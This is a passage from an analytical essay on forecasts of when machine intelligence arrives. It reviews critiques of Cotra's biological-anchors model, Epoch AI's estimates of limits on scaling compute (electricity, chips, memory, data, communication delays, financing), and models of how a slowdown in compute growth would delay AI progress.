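How much of the shortfall is due to algorithms depends on which figures are used. On Alexander's numbers, they account for about three-quarters of it on a log scale. Under Davidson's settings, as Crox reports them, algorithms would improve about 1.25-fold a year and raw compute would roughly double, whereas the actual rates were about threefold and fourfold. On those numbers, algorithms account for just over half of the shortfall and raw compute for the rest. If algorithms have improved more slowly than threefold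 a year, as some estimates suggest, their share is smaller still.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes. One was faster growth, which by itself moved the date from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox also lowered the estimate of the compute required. Davidson had assumed that AI needs about a million times as much effective compute to automate all tasks as to automate 1% of them. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Full automation would then need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox settled on about 2030 after considering scenarios that ranged from 2026 to 2035.

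The 2.5% figure is weak support for such a large change. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and admitted that the figure was hard to base on evidence. Little time is left for his earliest scenario, full automation by the end of 2026. The measured inputs therefore support moving the forecast from 2040 to the mid-2030s. The rest of the shift depends on a judgement about what share of AI research the systems of 2024 could do.

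### Does the forecast just assume Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model rested on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. The model's biological anchors would then contribute little to the conclusion that transformative AI is coming.

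Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first. If computing does get cheaper, the model is still useful for calculating when there will be enough of it. But the comparison understates the problem, because a meteor strike is very unlikely in any given decade, while many engineers expected chips to stop improving well before 2050.

The objection applies to the model as Cotra built it. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years in the model, so a dollar buys about 7,000 times as much computing in 2052 as in 2020, which supplies nearly four of the 12 powers of ten. Spending has reached its ceiling of 1% of the economy by then, so if computing had never become cheaper, only better algorithms (30% a year) and economic growth (3% a year) could have made up the difference. That would have taken about 30 more years and moved the median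 to the 2080s.

Cotra's assumption about computing prices matters less now that the other inputs are growing faster. At a combined growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, closing the same gap takes 11.7 years. Without the 1.32-fold a year that Cotra expected from cheaper computing, growth would be 8.1-fold a year and closing the gap would take 13.2 years, a year and a half longer. Both estimates assume that spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving as they have.

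Computing has also kept getting cheaper despite many predictions that it would stop. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress would soon end. They argued that the details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them, and that chips would soon produce more heat than anyone could remove. Solutions already existed in research laboratories, and chip makers adopted them when they had to. Similar warnings appeared in 1996.

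Nostalgebraist also argued, almost in passing, that Cotra had put her effort in the wrong place. She had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and her estimate for them relied largely on one paper about image recognition. This criticism has held up better than his main objection, because algorithms turned out to be the input she misjudged most.

### Can a new method make the comparison irrelevant?

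Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain's computing does not constrain when machine intelligence arrives, because machines will probably use different methods. The compute required depends on the method, and a new method can change that requirement by an amount that no smooth trend in algorithms would predict. He compared this to flight. Engineers could not build a useful aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and studying the energy use of birds would not have helped them predict when it would become possible.

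Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In a separate essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he said he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting bounds on the date, which is a more modest aim than estimating a median. Someone who accepts that the evolution anchor is more than enough compute, for example, can treat the year when that much becomes affordable as a late estimate, even if a method that needs much less compute turns up first.

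The record so far partly supports each side. Alexander points out that no new method has replaced the one Cotra assumed. AI has improved mainly because companies trained neural networks with more compute, and the gains have followed fairly regular trends. The biggest departure came in 2024, with models that reason at length before answering. He considers it too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind.

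Critics of Alexander disagree with him about 2024, arguing that reasoning models explain much of the recent acceleration. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's projection did not include the gain from extra inference compute. Others reply that cost soon limits this gain, because a model that runs for long enough becomes more expensive than a person. The dispute may not be resolvable, because it is partly about how large a change must be to count as a new method.

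Yudkowsky also argued that the date should be earlier than Cotra's whether or not a new method arrived. If existing methods would not produce machine intelligence until the 2050s, researchers would have three decades to find better ones. Alexander thinks this reasoning was sound, although progress has come from the existing methods. Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own. The clearest was a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030, which has not come due either.

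A later criticism concerns Cotra's adjustment for the difference between brains and algorithms. She estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. *Open Thread 422* reprints a comment by David Schneider-Joseph, who observed that she based this partly on comparisons between artificial devices and natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, even though algorithms were much worse in 2000, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. Alexander wondered whether everyone who had studied the report had missed this.

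It is becoming possible to test some of the anchors directly. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if algorithms improved threefold a year until its release in 2023. If they improved 10.7-fold a year instead, effective compute would have passed 10^28 FLOP in 2024 without producing machine intelligence. This counts only weakly against the lifetime anchor, because the anchor covered a range of values and Cotra gave it just 5% of the weight.

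Alexander also rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. That seems premature, since the anchor concerns whether training on short tasks could eventually produce a system that handles long ones. In the round-number example, that training took 10^31 FLOP, which effective compute would reach in about 2027.

According to Alexander, removing the extreme anchors and keeping only a brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days gives almost the same median forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Cotra's defenders can take this as a sign that averaging worked. Her critics point to the evolution anchor, where nematodes (tiny worms) account for nearly all of the computing, and doubt that the process that produced it can be trusted for the other anchors.

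### How much the hardware inputs mattered

Hardware may still matter a great deal, even though Cotra's error lay mostly elsewhere. An input that a forecaster predicts correctly causes no error, however much the date depends on it.

The XPT was a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model, which moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the difference came from slower falls in the price of computing and slower growth in spending after 2025. This 40-year shift was larger than the one in the other direction from the underestimate of algorithms.

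Predictions that run to 2100 can't be judged yet, but price-performance and spending have both recently grown at least as fast as Cotra assumed. Early evidence on spending suggests that her forecast was closer than the superforecasters', though also too low.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies the risks of AI, pointed out that Cotra should also have used ranges instead of single numbers for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. The single numbers made her forecast look more certain than it was. It gave less than a 10% chance of machine intelligence arriving as early as the median forecast of many people in the field today. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought.

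Newer forecasts still count compute but have largely stopped using the brain to estimate how much machine intelligence needs. *GATE* kept the earlier method and gives a median of 2034. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* instead uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR measures this on programming tasks. The forecasters extrapolate the trend to the point where AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and infer how much effective compute that would take. In most of their simulations, better software contributes more of the remaining progress than additional compute.

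The dates in forecasts built on hardware trends have been unstable for reasons that have little to do with chips. Between April and December 2025, the median forecast date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later. Most of the change came from a different model of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, rather than from new evidence.

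## How long can the present growth in computing last?

To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, companies need more electricity, chips, memory, data and money every year. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, estimated the largest training run that each of these except money would allow by the end of the decade. It also considered the delays from using very many chips together. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, then chips. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

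The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2029 and the forecast's limits in these years:

| Limit | Largest run possible in 2030 (FLOP) | When fivefold growth reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 2027 to 2029 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2027 to 2030 |
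| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2030 to 2033 |

Power and chips could run short sooner than the table suggests, because less of both will be available before 2030. Growth may also have slowed already. If the trend has held, the largest training runs of November 2026 use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed a run that size, but the companies have published little about their training runs since early 2025.

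### Electricity

In 2024, Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the whole system needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

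27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6,000 MW, or 6 gigawatts (GW)

Two of these inputs now look wrong, but the errors partly cancel. With the 1.33-fold gain that NVIDIA measured for 8-bit training, the run would need about 8.4 GW. But if chips become 40% more efficient each year, as the leading ones have, their efficiency will rise 7.5-fold in six years instead of fourfold. With both changes, the run would need about 4.5 GW.

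The 2024 forecast expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.04 GW for its computing hardware. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 GW by then, so growth at single sites may fall behind the trend in 2028. But the ranking includes planned sites only once construction has started, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company could still open a bigger one in 2028.

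Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for its model Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated that US data centres would have 90 GW of capacity by 2030, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW left for AI. If one company had a third of that 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to a single run, the run could use 8 GW. The 80% now looks too high, because Epoch AI has since estimated that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. If only a third of the company's power went to training, the run would get 3.3 GW.

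But AI companies now plan to have far more power than the forecast assumed. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, half of it would be enough for the 6 GW run, although chips from 2027 would need more power than those of 2030 to do the same run.

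The electricity grid is harder to expand quickly. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, the wait to connect a new power plant has averaged five years, and large transformers can take two years to arrive. Companies can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants on site, which can take under two years. Epoch AI estimated that powering a chip in 2030, including building the power plant, would cost about 40% of the chip's price. That is expensive, but a company that can already pay for the chips can afford it. The United States has built on this scale before, adding an average of 25 GW of gas-fired capacity a year in the 2000s.

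In a later projection, power still ran short before chips or money. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW if trends continued. That is four times the capacity of the largest planned site.

### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get at most about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million by 2030. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027.

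The forecast was that memory and packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, would limit chip production. TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month to 34,000 during 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year until 2026. On this basis, AI chip production was forecast to grow by 30% to 100% a year. If chips get 41% faster each year, the actual growth in computing power corresponds to about 77% more chips a year, which is within that range.

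Wafers themselves are a more distant limit. In 2024, AI chips used about 5% of the wafers from TSMC's 5-nanometre generation. If the number of AI chips grows 77% a year and the supply of advanced wafers grows 5% to 20% a year, then sometime between 2030 and 2032 AI chips would use as many wafers as one whole chip generation supplies. It could happen sooner because newer chips, such as the B200, contain more silicon. TSMC would then need new factories, which take four to five years to plan and build.

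Memory is already in short supply. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor for fast data access. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all the HBM they could make until 2026. One analyst firm expected HBM production to grow 45% a year, while sales of AI computing power have grown 150% a year. If both rates held, each unit of computing power sold would have about 40% less HBM than the year before.

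According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. The increase may come partly from newer chips having more memory, so it does not prove a shortage. But a larger share of spending on AI chip components now goes to the few companies that make HBM.

Buyers already want more computing than they can get. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion of planned investment, partly because some of that money goes to leases and power contracts. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), two researchers estimate that the number of tokens (pieces of text) the world's chips could process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing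 about tenfold.

The demand estimate is rough, and better use of chips makes up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But as long as demand exceeds supply, companies that use chips for training give up money they could have earned by using them to serve customers. Training could therefore slow even while chip production grows.

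### Data and communication delays

The largest known training sets of 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as much. Under Chinchilla scaling, developers increase the amount of training text in proportion to the size of the model, so training on 30 times as much text means a model 30 times as large and 900 times as much compute. Using the whole indexed web would therefore allow a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that level in late 2028.

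Images and video could roughly triple the supply of data, which would allow training runs about ten times as large. But nobody knows how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to. Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible, which is one reason its range for data is so wide.

Models can also generate training data. This works best where a computer can check the results, for instance by testing whether a program runs correctly. Epoch AI estimated that generating the data might take as much compute as training on it, which would double the compute needed for a run. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would delay a run of a given size by about five months. Generating data could take much more compute than that, however. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the network.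 A hundredfold increase would delay a run by almost three years.

Genewein and colleagues think data from simulations and from AI systems acting in the world may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly. But they consider it just as possible that present methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade.

Communication delays limit the size of a training run because a model learns from one batch of data at a time, adjusting its parameters before it starts on the next. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but beyond a certain size, larger batches add little. Each batch also passes through every layer of the network in turn, forwards and then backwards, which takes at least 110 microseconds per layer with eight chips in one server. If a batch has 60 million tokens and training lasts nine months, the largest possible run is about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Communication between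 servers raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

The distance between data centres does little to limit the size of a training run. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre linking data centres across the United States. Even with two such trips per batch, a 300-day run could process 240 million batches, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The connections also have to carry a lot of data, but companies can lay more fibre, which costs little compared with the chips.

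### Does each increase take longer than the last?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because large projects take longer to build. Nobody knows whether a thousandfold increase in computing would pay for itself, so investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Each decision has to wait for the lead time, the time from deciding to build computing capacity to using it. Lead times get longer as companies have to build more of what they need:

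| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

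On these estimates, each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, although the essay also gives a figure of eight months and describes four months as plausible. The essay put the value of OpenAI's computing at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

So far, spending has grown faster than the essay assumed. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million.

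At least one very large site is also ahead of the essay's schedule. Meta's Hyperion was due in late 2029 or 2030 according to the essay, but Epoch AI now expects it to be complete in 2028. The essay's other example, the site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026. By November it had 824 MW for computing hardware, or about 1.0 to 1.15 GW including cooling, so it was nearly on time.

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so a trillion dollars would pay for about 26 GW. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW by the end of 2027, it will have nearly half of that, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would take it to 26 GW in late 2028. That would be seven years earlier than the essay predicted, though the capacity would be spread over many sites and mostly rented. The 2028 date depends on an internal forecast that OpenAI may not meet.

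This test does not yet cover the longest lead times, because the industry has not had to wait for new chip factories built for AI. Companies also decided in 2024 or 2025 to build much of the capacity they are using in 2026, so any slowdown would take time to appear. Even OpenAI's plan implies that its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Across the industry, Epoch AI sees signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

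The essay also said its argument could fail if investors found out sooner whether more computing pays. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investors who see sales grow that fast have less reason to wait for the next data centre's results before paying for another.

### Who pays?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do much of the building. According to Quartz (2026), their combined capital spending rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' forecasts for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

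These companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. With Oracle included, their capital spending has grown about 70% a year while their operating cash flow has grown only 23%, and Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. Companies that spend more than they bring in must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

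The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to hold back the leading developers. Both could be right, since a developer with fast-growing sales can probably raise money more easily than a smaller company that has to borrow to buy chips.

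Anthropic's revenue appears to be more than enough to pay for its compute. By May 2026 its annualized revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion, while its compute was expected to cost about $6 billion in the second quarter, or $24 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3.4-fold a year since it first reached $1 billion, according to Epoch AI, roughly as fast as its planned spending on compute. These unaudited figures come from press reports and the companies' own statements. Annualized revenue is also extrapolated from a short period's sales, so it can overstate what a company will earn if growth stops.

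The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total triples each year, they will use about 80% of it within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will be using all of it in 2029. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

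With price-performance improving 49% a year, spending would then have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to keep the world's compute growing fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy now produces. Even if spending kept growing at its present rate of 70% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2031.

The limit on spending, unlike the energy limits on chips, depends on what investors expect to earn. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. If AI could do a large part of their work, spending several trillion dollars a year on computing could be profitable, and faster economic growth would make more money available. But if AI revenue growth slows, investors could cut spending well before electricity or chips run out. Spending can therefore keep growing faster than the economy into the 2030s only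 if AI becomes valuable enough to justify the expense, perhaps before it reaches machine intelligence.

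## If computing grew more slowly, how much later would machine intelligence come?

The arrival formula gives a rough answer. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and machine intelligence needs a million times today's effective compute, it arrives in 5.1 years. If compute instead grows 2.24-fold a year, which is half the original rate on a log scale, and algorithms keep improving threefold, the wait rises to 7.3 years. If the rate of algorithmic improvement also halves on a log scale, the wait is 10.2 years, twice the original.

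The length of the delay depends heavily on whether progress in algorithms needs growing compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that it does, and calculate how a slowdown would affect the time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete.

### Why time horizons might grow in step with computing

METR found that the time horizon of the best models at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew at a roughly constant rate over those years. Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

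time horizon = F(A × C)

A is the gain from better algorithms, C is training compute, and F can be any smooth function. They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments:

speed of improvement in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. This equation resembles the one Whitfill and Wu used, except that here compute is the only input to research. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when it grows more slowly, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

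If training and experiments each keep the same share of total compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the two assumptions combine into

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

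Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times better. The extra compute alone would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and the better algorithms bring that to 7.7 times.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours and the goal is a working month of 167 hours. The time horizon then has to double 3.4 times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, reaching the goal takes 13.5 months. If compute growth halves, it takes 27 months.

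The delay is longer for harder goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, is unsure whether AI would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years to automate coding. Going from 16 hours to 100 working years takes 13.6 doublings, or 4.5 years at four months per doubling. Halving the growth of compute would add another 4.5 years.

### A projection from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving as it had since 2018, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

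If compute growth slows, the model projects that AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years compared with what the trend suggests. It is longer because AI systems reach any given task length later at 80% than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

For a sudden slowdown, the delay can be written as

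delay = (date on the old trend − date of the slowdown) × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

For example, if the growth rate of compute fell to a quarter of its old value at the start of 2028, a milestone due in spring 2029 would come four years late, and one due in spring 2030 would come seven years late. These delays are about as long as those in the projection. A milestone due before 2028 would not be delayed.

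This makes the projection sensitive to the pace of progress before the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, and in late 2025 a time horizon of one month was roughly six doublings away. If the doubling time were four months instead, six doublings would take two years, and models would reach a one-month time horizon in late 2027, before the slowdown begins. However, a one-month time horizon on programming tasks is not machine intelligence, and any further progress needed could still come after growth in compute slows.

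The spending forecast may also be out of date, since OpenAI appears to have raised its plans for 2027. More compute by 2027 would bring forward anything AI achieves by then. But it could also make the later slowdown sharper, because OpenAI would already be spending much more when it had to pay for each further doubling.

### How well the model holds up

If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute on log scales should be a straight line for any set of models that share the same algorithms, with the same slope for every set. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

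The line flattened slightly for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the larger ones with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have trained a model to predict text equally well, which raised the share explained to 94.9%.

They do not regard this as decisive, because it covers only two families and other theories could also predict a straight line. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

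A curve that flattens as compute grows fits the data a little better than a straight line, explaining 97.2% of the variation, but the two give very different forecasts. The slowdown delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by two years with the straight line and by seven with the curve. Thirty data points from two families are too few to choose between these delays with much confidence.

Leaving out researchers' labour matters less. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that with labour included, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The estimate assumes OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. If investors lost interest, hiring would probably slow along with chip purchases, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

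The model also rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, because it assumes that extra AI researchers have no effect unless compute grows too. If AI labour can replace experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, slower compute growth would cause a much shorter delay, or possibly none.

Recent progress is harder to reconcile with the model. Time horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute had grown at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons. A doubling time of four months means eightfold growth a year, so if the two rates were still proportional, OpenAI's compute should also have been growing about eightfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025.

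Kokotajlo thinks the most likely explanation is that in 2024 companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies can quickly increase reinforcement learning's share of training compute only until it makes up most of the total. After that, he expects progress to return towards its long-run average. If he is right, the four-month doubling time will not last, and the proportional relationship may hold again.

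### A delay of about a year

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, found a smaller effect when it lowered its forecast of compute growth. Its earlier forecast, the *Compute Forecast* accompanying the near-future AI scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027. That rate combines 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's AI compute with 1.5-fold annual growth in the company's share of it.

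In December 2025, the group assumed slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff. This added about a year to its forecast of when AI will be able to do the work of a company's best programmers, but faster and in many copies. The earlier model had also left out compute for experiments as an input to research, and including it added about another year.

The effect is smaller partly because the model includes AI's own contribution to research, which can speed up progress without more compute. The milestone also comes fairly soon, so a gradual slowdown has less time to delay it.

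The forecasters also prefer a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. They reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite. Suppose, for example, that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take

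4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If slower compute growth made every doubling take twice as long, all the doublings together would take 80 months instead of 40. The delay would therefore be at most 40 months, however long the tasks are. With an ordinary exponential trend, the delay has no maximum.

Changing from a superexponential to an exponential trend moves the date Kokotajlo's model gives for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. If he also uses the recent four-month doubling time, the exponential trend gives 2030. Both changes are at least about as large as the effect of slower growth in compute and staff. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's own median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A one-year delay from slower compute is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the forecast.

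### What happens when spending stops growing

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov considers a sharper slowdown. He calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems would grow 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while their cost would grow about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable.

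If the largest budget stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take nearly four times as long, until about 2050.

In the comments on the post, Nesov accepted that budgets would probably keep rising slowly as the largest companies became richer. If investment grew 10% a year, compute would grow about 55% a year and complete the second 2,000-fold increase around 2045. He expects this growth to be uneven, and imagines a crash in the early 2030s that bankrupts many AI companies, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

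Under the proportional relationship, Nesov's original slowdown would lengthen a four-month doubling time to 15 months. Going from month-long to year-long tasks would then take 4.5 years instead of 14 months.

The slowdown could be worse than that because text is running out. Nesov points out that mixture-of-experts models need more text than ordinary models to make the best use of compute. For a very sparse model, which uses only a thirty-second of its network for each word, he estimates 400 trillion tokens for the largest run of 2026 and 1,400 trillion for one in 2028. When he wrote, the largest disclosed training sets contained about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but repeating it 30 times or more would help much less. The second 2,000-fold increase would therefore improve models less than the first, unless other kinds of data replaced text.

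A reader of the post argued that chips improve because companies spend more and more on research, so price-performance may stop improving if spending on chips levels off. Nesov answered that chip research takes many years to pay off, and that the industry has yet to see most of the benefit from the spending of the 2020s. If the reader is right, 1.4-fold growth is too optimistic for the 2030s and 2040s.

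Slower compute growth may also take time to affect AI. Another reader guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use large systems well, and they can keep finding better algorithms with the compute they already have. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, however, algorithms adjust to a change in compute growth within months. With a lag of two or three years, a slowdown in 2028 would have little effect on milestones due by 2030 but would still affect later ones.

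Nesov does not particularly expect his scenario, which requires that AI earns too little to justify larger budgets and that no new method takes over. In 2025 it was unclear whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. In one study he cites, trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark. That study covered short training runs with early methods, so it is weak evidence about what much longer training can achieve.

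### The case for waiting decades

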